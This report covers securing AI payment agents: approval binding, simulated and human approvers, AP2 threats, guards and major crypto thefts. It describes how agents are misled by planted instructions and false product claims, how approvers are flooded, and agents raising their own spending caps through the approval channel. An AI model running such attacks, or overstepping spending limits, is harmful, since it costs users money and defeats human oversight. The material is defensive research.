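4. **Single use.** The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the Δ it stored. If the agent sends different details in the meantime, the gateway refuses them.

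Because the phone signs a challenge built from *h*, this extends dynamic linking from the amount and payee to every detail of the transaction.

An approver can only object to what they can see, so the card lists every recipient in its title, reveals invisible characters and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. The binding holds for any number of sessions under three assumptions:

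- The person decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the phone's owner can enrol the first key.
- The page showing the card displays the same transaction that the phone signs.

The Tamarin analysis also showed that the guarantee fails if any one of these assumptions is dropped. The third is necessary because a passkey signs a challenge without displaying it, which is also the weakness of the plain security key. ASU assumes the phone and the gateway's page are trustworthy, whereas Countersign gives the service evidence about the phone and the app. A Countersign-style app that displayed ASU's card would combine the two designs.

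Many tools for building agents don bind an approval to the exact action that executes. Kodathala and colleagues could test eight approval mechanisms for this, and in four of them someone could change the action after it was approved. The Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to change a signed mandate. But its sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two different payees could look the same.

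### How much the trusted card helps

In tests, ASU's binding blocked every scripted attempt to change a payment after approval or to reuse the approval. The same attempts succeeded every time when an approval covered only a session or a run of the agent.

Binding cannot help if the approver agrees to the wrong payment. Kodathala and colleagues studied this using 609 pairs of user tasks and planted instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent described the harmless action the user wanted while requesting the planted one. When the simulated approver saw only the agent's description, the attack succeeded 54% of the time. With the trusted card, it succeeded 3% of the time, and all the remaining successes were actions that the policy allowed without approval. In the banking tasks, the success rate fell from 67% to zero.

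These figures are for an ideal approver that compares every detail on the card with the user's task. The researchers also simulated one that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. With that approver, the card did not lower the rate from 0.54. The rate fell to 0.05 only when they removed the explanation, which suggests that a payment guard should hide the explanation by default or leave it out.

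A card that showed only the payee and amount did almost as well in the banking tasks, with a rate of 1% for the ideal approver. Ordinary dynamic linking may therefore be enough for a simple invoice. In a wider set of tasks with honest descriptions, a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked details let through 20% of attacks with the short card and 6% with the full one. The short card did worse because it left out details such as the text of an email or an extra recipient.

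The researchers then asked 15 language models to act as approvers, a job that some companies already give to models. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests with only the agent's description and 98% with the trusted card. The weakest model caught 90% with the card.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals were due to the test materials. The researchers had replaced message text with placeholders, and 88 of the 103 refusals mentioned the placeholders. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The treasury could therefore use a model to screen requests before they reach the employee, but it would need to measure false alarms on its own invoices.

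The separate phone made no measurable difference in the tests. A trusted card on the agent's own computer performed the same in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The other three differed because only ASU let the approver grant permission for similar actions in future. This is consistent with Breckenridge and colleagues' theorem, because the tests never let the agent tamper with the computer's approval screen, which made the screen in effect a trusted device. A company that can't guarantee the same protection on an employee's laptop still needs a separate device. The phone's signature also gives the company a record that an auditor can check later.

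### Valid signatures on a misleading display

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit, at the time the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a smart-contract wallet that needed signatures from at least three authorised people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the signers managed it through the website of Safe{Wallet}, a provider of such wallets. The attackers had altered the site's code. The signers appear to have seen a routine transfer on the site, but their signatures were valid for a different transaction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet.

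According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the security firm Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer. The wallet's rules worked correctly, since they required three signatures and three people had signed.

In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis says the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on their hardware device. Those details would have been hard to check. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what typical wallets would have displayed for the intended and the altered transaction. The two displays differed slightly, but both were mostly data that a person cannot read. The clearest sign of the change was an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type a month earlier.

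Blind signing means approving data without understanding it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) argues that this is a general problem with crypto wallets, because their designers built signing for computers to verify, not for people to interpret.

The Bybit case also shows a limit of Breckenridge and colleagues' result. Their model counts a message as approved if the device showed it and the person confirmed it, even if the message was unreadable. They explicitly leave aside how devices should present messages and whether people understand them. A hardware wallet could therefore meet both channel requirements and still let its owner approve a theft.

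Requiring several signers reduces the risk only if their mistakes are independent. If two employees each independently approved 20% of bad payments, both would approve about 4% of them. But if both rely on the same altered website, they may approve the same bad payment.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler contract that allowed only ordinary transfers, which wallets can display in readable form. They add that an internal service checking each transaction against fixed policies might have prevented the theft. The treasury's guard is such a service. Its mandate allows only invoice payments and currency conversions, so it would block a transaction that handed over control of the wallet, whatever appeared on the employee's screen. A company that lets employees approve exceptions should not let them approve certain actions, including a transfer of wallet control.

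### Approval fatigue

People also approve harmful requests that they could have understood. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve because they have to approve so much. Neither Breckenridge and colleagues nor Kodathala and colleagues tested their designs on people, so evidence about this must come from other sources.

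The largest study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

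Anthropic published these results in support of Auto Mode, which replaces most approvals and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Someone approving a payment from their employer's account might be more careful. The decline within a session is still a warning for any system that requires frequent approvals.

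Other evidence suggests that unclear requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reported incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned off approval requests or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not make the action's effect clear.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that has an ordinary name but contains the full invoice data. Because the tool and recipient are both permitted, an exact description of this final step would not reveal the problem.

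Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests:

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, plus the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

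Each version had only 20 participants, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The overall trend is clearer and supports showing the matching purchase order and the mandate's relevant limit on the treasury's card, along with the payment. But even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, in short sessions where half of all requests were harmful. An employee who sees one fraudulent invoice among hundreds of genuine ones has less reason to be alert.

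An attacker can exploit such errors by having the agent send many requests. Without limits on the number of requests, this flooding always succeeded against Kodathala and colleagues' simulated approver. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, which reduced the success rate to 45–60%. The rate remains high because the attacker still gets several tries. If a person wrongly approves 24% of harmful requests, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is roughly 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. This assumes that each decision is independent, but a real employee might become suspicious after the first strange request.

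Asking for approval less often can help if the remaining requests are the important ones. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who grew less careful with each request. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when approvers were asked about every action, 62% when they were never asked, and 31% when they were asked only about amounts and new payees. In that last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The results depend on assumptions about fatigue, so the ranking could differ for real people.

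A standing approval for similar payments also reduces the number of requests, but it makes each mistake more harmful. In one test, letting a careless simulated approver grant such permissions raised the attack success rate from 0.30 to 0.70, because one approval also covered later actions.

At $60,000 a month, the treasury agent's invoices would be roughly 14 payments of $4,200. The mandate already covers routine ones, so the employee might see only a few requests a month, for new suppliers and larger amounts. That leaves time to check a new supplier's account details by calling a number the company already had on file.

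## Valid signatures on unwanted transactions

When an employee approves an invoice on a trusted device, the company gets a signature it can show to a bank or an auditor. People might take that signature as proof of three different claims:

- **Integrity:** nobody has changed the data since the signing.
- **Authorisation:** the principal allowed this transaction, either by approving it or by signing a mandate that covers it.
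- **Intent:** the principal wanted the result.

The mathematics of signatures guarantees a transaction's integrity as long as the key is secure. Authorisation also depends on whose key it was and what that person thought they were signing. The Bybit signatures were valid, but the signers apparently believed they were approving a routine transfer. Even together, integrity and authorisation do not establish that the transaction was intended.

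### A purchase that passes every check

Suppose the company also has a shopping agent for office supplies. An employee asks it to buy toner for the office printer and signs a mandate for one cartridge, from one named merchant, for up to $150. The merchant sells a $90 cartridge that fits the printer and a $140 cartridge that fits only a newer model. The $140 cartridge's description falsely claims that it has replaced the $90 one. The agent relies on this and buys the $140 cartridge.

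Every signature is valid, and the merchant, quantity and price are within the mandate. The merchant ships what the agent ordered, but the company cannot use it. The employee could have prevented this by putting the right product number in the mandate, but that would have meant doing most of the shopping themselves.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested planted claims of this kind on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. A single claim about stock or a product's successor made the agent switch from the cheaper item to a more expensive one in 73.3% of attempts. Two other attacks planted commands instead. One got the agent to fetch another user's payment details (90%), and the other produced a cart that did not match what the user had seen (56%).

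Training a model to ignore commands in product pages does not help against a false fact, because there is no command to ignore. The factual attack worked on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so training can probably produce resistance. But neither a model's price nor its maker predicted its resistance, so a buyer would have to test each model.

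Louck and colleagues also built a defence that ties each request for payment details to the user's own session and each item in the cart to the listing the user saw. It blocked both command attacks without false alarms. The factual attack leaves no mismatch to detect, so the defence can only ask the user to confirm spending that the original request did not authorise. In the toner example, the employee had already authorised up to $150, so the defence would probably not ask for confirmation.

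Researchers had found related problems in version 0.1 of AP2. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) planted an instruction in a product description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. The mandates remained valid, although six of the ten rankings clearly contradicted the user's request. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.1 did not require verifiers to refuse a mandate they had already accepted, or to check that it was for the right merchant. Version 0.2 added protection against reuse, but it cannot prevent a misleading description from influencing the agent before anyone signs.

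### Forty-eight threats to AP2

Aviv and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, analysed version 0.2 by dividing a purchase into five phases:

1. **Preparation:** the parties set up keys, credentials and the records that agents use to find each other.
2. **Context:** the agent assembles the cart and payment options, and the merchant signs the checkout.
3. **Authorisation:** the user signs the mandates, or the agent signs them within the user's conditions.
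4. **Verification:** the merchant and payment companies check the mandates and complete the payment.
5. **Retention:** the parties keep mandates and receipts for audits and disputes.

If the user is absent, they sign the open mandates before the agent assembles the cart. Whether the user is present or absent, much of what shapes a mandate never becomes part of it, including catalogue text, tool results and messages between agents.

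The threats also depend on how a company builds its system, which AP2 does not specify. The analysis covers five architectures. The simplest has one shopping agent and one merchant agent. The second gives each side its own tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. The third has several cooperating agents on each side, and the fourth puts a marketplace in front of many sellers. In the fifth, buyer and seller share a tool server, so an attacker who takes it over can influence both.

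The researchers identified 48 threats, eight of which they rated high in at least one architecture.

| Family | Threats | Rated high | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | 2 | Catalogue text leads to a mandate the user would not want |
| Authority spoofing | 9 | 1 | A service accepts a request from the wrong role |
| Supply chain and trust roots | 13 | 3 | An agent connects to a false tool |
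| State binding | 9 | 1 | Unsigned data influences a fraud check |
| Accountability | 7 | 1 | A platform mixes up two merchants' records |

The rating is the average of two scores out of ten, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks had so far appeared only in demonstrations. One score measures the severity of the flaw, and the other measures how much features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use, amplify it. Catalogue text that misleads an agent scores 8.3 and 6.5, so its rating is 0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.2, just above the threshold of 7. Reusing a mandate is a more severe flaw, at 8.9, but scores only 4.0 for amplification with a single agent, so its rating is 6.3. The eight threats with high ratings are therefore not necessarily the ones that could cost the most money.

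Eight independent raters applied the same method to a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the original band. This suggests the method is consistent, but not that it measures the right thing.

### What the demonstrations showed

Aviv and colleagues built five demonstrations that together cover all eight high-rated threats. The one closest to the toner example starts with a user who wants a camera for no more than $50:

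1. The shopping system includes a sub-agent that compares each draft mandate with the user's request. A software update has relaxed its instructions, so it now accepts differences that appear justified.
2. The merchant's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The draft mandate copies the range and leaves out any limit on who may receive the money.
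4. The sub-agent raises no objection. The trusted surface shows the user both changes as a normal allowance for checkout, and the user signs.
5. The merchant charges $80.

The $80 limit was visible on the screen, so the user formally authorised it. To prevent this, the researchers recommend a fixed rule outside the model that rejects any draft above the user's stated limit. The screen should also show the exact maximum and warn the user if the mandate allows payment to any payee. Merchant text may be used as a source for the price, but never as a reason to raise the limit.

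The other four demonstrations concern authorisation, because they let someone use access or avoid a check that AP2's signatures do not cover.

| Weak point | What an attacker gains | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tool names on a shared tool layer | A rival seller learns transaction details and uses them to reach the credential provider's tools | Tie each tool to one server; require every caller to sign with its identity and role |
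| One store of payment tokens for many merchants | A merchant obtains tokens that belong to a rival's customers | Record which merchant each token belongs to and check it on every request |
| Loose matching of the protocol's identifier | The purchase falls back to version 0.1 and loses the newer protections | Require an exact match, or stop the purchase |
| Unsigned risk data | Someone with a stolen card avoids an extra identity check | Accept risk data only under the signature of an authorised source |

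The researchers ran all of these attacks on their own testbed. The results show that the attacks are possible under particular conditions, such as the relaxed instructions in the camera example, but not how often those conditions occur.

The team also built a scanner that checks an AP2 system for the threats in its catalogue. With all its methods enabled, the scanner found 14 of the 18 known weaknesses in the testbed. The four it missed were all semantic manipulation, the family of threats that concerns intent.

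### What the specification leaves to implementers

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection. For several threats to integrity and authorisation, it requires checks, such as checks of the hashes that tie each payment to its checkout.

Its defense against a manipulated product choice is weaker. The merchant's signature protects the offer from alteration, and the user's conditions keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded", at $150 in the toner example. This is useful protection against a large loss, but the agent can still buy the wrong cartridge.

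The bound also exists only if someone fills in the conditions. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them out, and that AP2's software library reports no violation when the list of conditions is empty. In that mode, the user still sees the final cart, so the protection depends on the user noticing a mistake. The sample agent for purchases without the user present sets a price range and a list of payees.

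Whether an open mandate can be reused also depends partly on the implementation. Zheng and colleagues note in *ActWithin* that a payment mandate can limit the number of payments as well as their total. But payment companies "may" reject overlapping mandates, so a company could accept them and still be compliant. Implementers also have to decide how to secure tool servers, control changes to an agent's instructions, and keep different merchants' data apart.

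### Whether a second model can judge intent

A language model can read the employee's request and judge whether a transaction fits it, even when the request implies a condition that nobody has written down for a program to check. Ghosh compared such a reviewer with Proof-Gated Signing, the guard that attaches conditions to a transaction and undoes it if they fail. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, saw the task and the decoded transaction, with labels for known addresses. In a second version of the test, it also saw a simulation of the result.

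The comparison used 60 harmful and 60 honest scenarios. The reviewer prevented 58.3% of the attacks, with or without the simulation, and the guard prevented 93.3%. Both stopped all 20 attacks of four kinds, such as a request to take over the company's vault. The results for the other eight kinds, with five attacks each, were:

| Attack | Reviewer | Reviewer with simulation | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
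| Invoice payment sent to the attacker | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Payment to a look-alike address | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Trade on a fake exchange | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich attack | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Exchange contract replaced after the check | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Token fee raised after the check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Deposit to a fake bridge | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow drain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simulation changed which attacks the reviewer stopped, but not how many. It exposed the fake exchange, which paid out almost nothing. But when an attacker planned to replace an exchange's program later, the simulation showed a normal trade. The reviewer approved all five of those attacks with the simulation, compared with two without it. A company that gives a reviewer a simulation should therefore also warn the reviewer that the result may change before execution.

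The reviewer also recognised a kind of risk that the guard does not assess. Without the simulation, and before any attacker had acted, it refused all five trades that were open to a sandwich attack because the agent had set the minimum proceeds to zero. But it also refused five harmless trades with the same setting.

In these tests, adding the reviewer to the guard would not have stopped any more attacks, because the guard's four failures were all slow drains and the reviewer approved those too. The reviewer would also have refused some honest transactions, since it approved only 85% of them without the simulation and 98% with it.

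The comparison provides little evidence about unwanted purchases from honest sellers, because all the harmful scenarios involved an attacker. The guard's 93.3% therefore doesn't measure how well it judges intent, and a guard of this kind could approve the toner purchase.

A reviewer might judge the toner purchase better if it could check which cartridge fits the printer. It would need a source independent of the product page the agent used, such as the printer maker's compatibility list, because the same false claim could mislead both. Language models did well as approvers in Kodathala and colleagues' tests, but the harmful action in those tests usually differed visibly from the user's task.

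### Twenty episodes with live agents

Ghosh's scripted attacks assume the agent has already fallen for them. To see how often that happens, Ghosh also had two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku, each attempt the same ten tasks once with a test wallet. Six of the tasks contained a planted trick.

In eight of the twelve episodes with a trick, the agent did not fall for it. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange. Neither followed an instruction in a tool's output to pay a fee; Haiku abandoned that task, while Opus completed the trade. Opus also refused a malicious token giveaway and a request to transfer ownership of the vault. Haiku, by its own account, tried to comply with both, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked the attempts.

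The remaining trick worked on both models. The task's documentation named a fake bridge, a service that claimed to accept tokens on one blockchain and release them on another. Both agents proposed the deposit, and the guard refused it because money would leave the wallet and nothing of equal value would come back in the same transaction. The request itself showed no sign of fraud, since a deposit to a real bridge contains the same steps. The guard would therefore refuse a real bridge too, so a company that uses bridges has to approve each one in advance.

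The results for capable models are encouraging, but the sample is small. Ghosh also told the agents they were on a test network, which may have affected how careful they were.

### What the signed records prove in a dispute

If the company complains about the toner, the signed records can settle some of the facts. AP2 requires anyone using them in a dispute to check every signature, recompute the hash of the merchant's checkout, and confirm that each receipt belongs to its mandate. If everything matches, the records show what the employee authorised, what the merchant offered and what the payment companies accepted. They would disprove a claim by the merchant that the price was $190, or by the company that it never signed the mandate.

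*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for shopping agents, considers such mandates strong evidence for the facts signed in them. But the mandates do not show that the cart matched the person's request, and they exist only where the merchant has adopted the protocol.

The claim that misled the agent may also be missing from the signed records, because it appeared in the merchant's catalogue, and the merchant could correct that page the next day. A company that wants to prove what its agent read should save a dated copy of each listing with the mandate.

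AP2 leaves others to decide how disputes are handled, how long records are stored and how they are retrieved. In a dispute, the bank might hold only the payment mandate. It would have to get the checkout mandate, which covers the purchase itself, from the merchant or the shopping agent, and either may have an interest in the outcome. On a marketplace, the signed records might name the marketplace but not the seller responsible for the listing.

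de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, separate six questions that a dispute may raise: whether the agent had permission, what it did, whether that met its obligation, who caused any failure, what the loss was, and who should pay. Mandates mainly answer the first question, and records of the agent's actions can answer the second.

To answer the rest, they propose a signed description of the task and its success criteria, written before the agent starts. Several checkers, which may include programs, language models and people, then compare the evidence with those criteria. Any significant payment or refund requires evidence at least as strong as the parties agreed to accept.

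For the toner, the criterion could be "fits our printer", which a checker could test against the maker's list. The proposal would not help if the employee had never stated the requirement. It also works best if someone holds the money until the check is complete. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, which does this and has a specialised agent evaluate the goods or service before the seller gets paid. They warn that the evaluator becomes a target for attack.

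### Who should bear the loss

Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to exercise judgement. In one example, a family asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

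OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids part of this problem by having the user approve every purchase. Wagman expects that requirement to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time does little more than speed up checkout. The existing card dispute process may still help the family, but Wagman argues that it does not clearly establish who pays when the agent's judgement was at fault.

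Wagman proposes three changes. The first is a mandate that includes the user's priorities and the conditions under which the agent must ask the user. Some of these terms are easy to enforce. If a merchant's signed checkout recorded whether a ticket is refundable, a guard could apply the rule "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A preference for a relaxing holiday would still need judgement.

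The second is a rule, agreed in advance, for dividing losses among users, agent providers, merchants, platforms and payment companies. One option is to assign each loss to the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. When chip cards arrived, the card industry similarly shifted certain counterfeit losses to whichever party had not adopted the technology, which encouraged upgrades. Under such a rule, the merchant would probably pay for the toner, since accurate listings cost it little. The agent's provider would probably pay for the flights on the wrong weekend, but if the family had never stated the weekend, the loss might reasonably stay with them.

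The third is a duty of loyalty. If a platform earns fees or advertising money from merchants, its agent may favour those merchants without the user knowing. A valid signature on the purchase would not reveal this.

### Insurance for broken promises

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose a form of insurance in which the agent's provider backs specific promises with its own money. Each promise consists of a program φ, its settings θ and a fixed payout *p*. The program checks the record *T* of the agent's tool calls, and φ(*T*; θ) returns "satisfied" or "violated". For payments, the settings are the list of approved merchants and the cap on each amount.

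The provider deposits a reserve in a smart contract, which also stores hashes of the program and its settings so that nobody can change them later. A claim then works as follows:

1. As the agent works, its software signs a fingerprint of the record so far after every entry and sends it to the user.
2. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and deposits a bond.
3. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and runs the program.
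4. If the program finds a violation, or the record is missing or altered, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond.

In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the 298 clean runs. Detection was above 90% for successful prompt injections but below 20% in a customer-service benchmark, where users often gave permission in conversation, which the program could not check. After the researchers changed the software in two of the benchmarks to record more of this information as structured data, overall detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%. A treasury that collects approvals on a trusted device would already have such structured records.

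Hua and colleagues argue that the payment check could have identified both the Bankrbot transfer and the Lobstar Wilde loss if the software had recorded the recipient and amount. But the payout is fixed and may not match the loss. Suppose the treasury agent's provider promises to pay $5,000 if the agent pays anyone outside the supplier list. Each promise pays out at most once per session, so if the agent sends a thief four payments of $4,200 in one session, the company loses $16,800 and receives $5,000.

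A larger payout would cover more of the loss but give a dishonest user more reason to trick the agent into a violation. The researchers accept this risk because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever a user tells it. They also warn that a provider could trigger violations in its own sessions to empty the reserve before real customers claim.

The payment promise would not cover the toner purchase, because the merchant was on the list and the price was below the cap. The system covers only violations of rules that a program can check against the record. To insure against buying the wrong cartridge, the company and the provider would have to agree on such a rule beforehand, such as a list of product numbers that fit the printer.

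## Compromised policies and signers

A guard enforces whatever mandate it holds, so someone who can rewrite the treasury agent's mandate does not need to mislead the agent or the employee with the trusted device. They can raise the invoice limit from $5,000 to $200,000, add their own address to the supplier list, register their own key as the agent's and request one payment. The guard will approve the payment because it meets the rewritten mandate.

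### What the power to change a mandate is worth

Whoever can change a mandate has the power granted by that mandate and by any other they could replace it with. Let *V* be the largest amount that could leave the account under any mandate the change procedure would accept. An attacker who takes over the procedure can take *V*, so the procedure needs at least as much protection as a single payment of *V*.

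For the treasury agent, *V* is the whole $200,000. Suppose an $8,000 invoice needs an employee's approval on a trusted device, while an administrator can raise the limits with a password. An attacker would target the password, so the trusted device would protect very little.

The company can also make *V* smaller. For example, its smart-contract wallet could reject invoice payments above $10,000 each or $30,000 a day, even if the guard approves them, and let only the owner key change those ceilings. The administrator could still adjust the everyday limits below them, but someone who stole the administrator's password could take at most $30,000 a day in invoice payments. The owner key would still need protection worth $200,000. Since the company would use that key only a few times a year, a slow procedure for using it would cause little inconvenience.

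By the same reasoning, permission to install the guard's software, edit the supplier list or choose the source of prices can be as powerful as permission to raise the mandate's limits.

### How a correct guard comes to enforce the wrong rule

The most direct way for an attacker to change the policy is to use a stolen administrator account. The guard receives the change from a valid login and logs it as the administrator's.

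An insider who maintains the supplier list could add a firm they own and send four invoices of $4,200 a day, all within the mandate. A vendor that runs guards for many companies has similar power over all of them. Catena writes that its enclave-enforced policies leave "no master key to misuse, not even Catena's". That claim is about who can get around a policy, but a customer's own administrators can still change the policy, and the enclave will enforce the new version just as strictly.

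A tampered software update can change how the guard applies the mandate without changing the mandate's text. In the Bybit theft, altered code on a wallet provider's website misled the people signing. Altered code in a guard could do more damage, because nobody looks at the payments it approves.

The guard also relies on outside data. Suppose a euro is worth $1.15, but the guard's price source reports $1.00, and an attacker has pushed the exchange's rate down to the same figure. If the agent sells 25,000 euro stablecoins, worth $28,750, for $25,000, the guard records no loss. Four such trades would lose $15,000, three times the loss budget, while the guard's running total of losses stayed at zero. False identity data is simpler to exploit. If an employee believes an email saying that a supplier has a new address and updates the list, the guard will allow payments to the thief and block payments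 to the supplier's real address.

Some wrong rules are honest mistakes, such as a limit in dollars that the software reads as cents. Others come from letting the agent draft its own limits. This is convenient because the agent already has the invoices, but a misled agent can propose limits that are too high. The person who signs the draft should compare it with figures from another source, such as last month's accounts.

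The risk is greater if the agent can also approve the draft. In 2026, Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents in tests could raise their own spending caps when they had access to the approval channel. Circle, which provides the wallets, responded by adding a warning to its documentation against giving agents access to email. The advice is sound, but it relies on each customer to protect the cap, and the treasury agent has to read email because its invoices arrive there.

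### An error in a 300-line guard

The mistake can be in the guard itself. Proof-Gated Signing, which simulates a transaction and attaches conditions to it, treats any loss that is not a payment to an approved payee as unexplained. Its first version wrongly counted the full amount in the agent's instruction as paid, even if the payee received less.

Suppose the treasury agent pays the $4,200 invoice in a token that takes a 10% fee from every transfer. The wallet's balance falls by $4,200 and the guard credits a payment of $4,200, so the unexplained loss is zero and the payment passes. But the supplier receives only $3,780, and the other $420 can go to the token's owner.

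After an independent audit found the flaw, Ghosh changed the rule to credit the smaller of the intended amount and the amount the payee received in the simulation. In the example, the guard now credits $3,780, finds an unexplained loss of $420 and refuses the payment.

Ghosh points out that a correct proof does not make a weak policy strong. Here, the solver correctly proved that the unexplained loss was within the limit at every price in the band, but the formula for that loss left out the fee.

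The guard's developer missed the error even though the code is only about 300 lines long, which easily meets Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. The auditor recomputed every reported number and checked the code against the theorem. A company that writes its own guard should budget for a similar outside review and repeat it when the rules change.

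An attacker who takes over this guard can do more than one who exploits a flaw in it, because the guard writes the conditions that the wallet contract tests. The attacker can write conditions that any outcome would meet, or use the wallet's option to execute transactions without conditions, which the guard uses for its simulations. Ghosh suggests a wallet rule that accepts only guarded transactions. This would block transactions without conditions, but the attacker could still write conditions that any outcome would meet. To limit the loss from a compromised guard, the contract needs limits that the guard cannot change.

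### What attestation proves

Running the guard in an enclave makes the guard harder to alter. In an attestation, the processor signs a hash of the code it has loaded. If that hash matches the hash of the version the company reviewed, and the hardware is sound, the enclave is running that version.

An attestation does not show that the program's rules are right or that its inputs are true. The first version of Ghosh's guard would have produced a valid attestation and still have approved the payment with the 10% fee. An enclave that receives a euro price of $1.00 will calculate the loss from that price even if it is wrong, and it cannot detect that a supplier's address belongs to a thief.

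The hash may also omit the mandate. If the program reads its limits from a file after it starts, someone could raise the invoice limit to $200,000 without changing the hash of the code. The enclave can fix this by including a hash of the current mandate in what it signs. The company would then know which mandate was in force, but someone would still have to judge whether it was a good one.

### Three layers under one administrator

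Suppose the treasury company runs the agent on one server and the guard on another, and keeps the signing key in a cloud key service. These three layers are not independent if they all belong to the same cloud account and one administrator installs software on both servers through the same deployment system.

| Layer | What it should prevent | What someone with the administrator's login can do |
|---|---|---|
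| Agent's server | A stranger sending requests | Send requests as the agent |
| Guard | Payments outside the mandate | Replace the guard or its mandate |
| Key service | Signatures that the guard has not approved | Let another program request signatures |

One stolen login is enough to take the $200,000. The thief would not need all three rows, because anyone with permission to use the key service can bypass the guard.

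To see how much this matters, suppose each layer has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent and a thief needs all three, the chance of a theft is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. Now add a 1% chance that someone takes over the shared login. The total chance is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02³ ≈ 1%

This is about 1,250 times higher. A fourth layer under the same administrator would lower this probability by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. These probabilities are invented, but with any realistic figures the shared login would account for nearly all of the risk.

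Layers can also share their rules. Catena describes four layers: guardrails that customers set for their agents, the application's policy, the check at signing, and smart contracts that encode the customer's guardrails. These can protect against a bug in any one layer. But if a company managed all four from a single account, a thief who got into that account could loosen them all, and a typo in a limit could reach every layer.

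A company can find such overlaps by listing, for each layer, every person, account and system that can change it. If one of them can change both the guard and the signer, the company should count the two as a single layer of protection against the compromise of that person, account or system.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies involvement. Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, gives the sequence from Binance's incident report:

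1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems went looking for an AI coding tool and installed tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.
2. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to run a coding test on his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.
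3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June, and it held a token that allowed him to deploy programs.
4. On 29 October, they used his stolen credentials to deploy a program that reached Binance's internal signing service.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that a private key had leaked. As at Resolv, the attackers did not need a key, because they could get the signer to sign. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* adds that at least one of the wallets used multi-party computation, the technique behind threshold signing, which does not help if the parties sign whatever an attacker requests.

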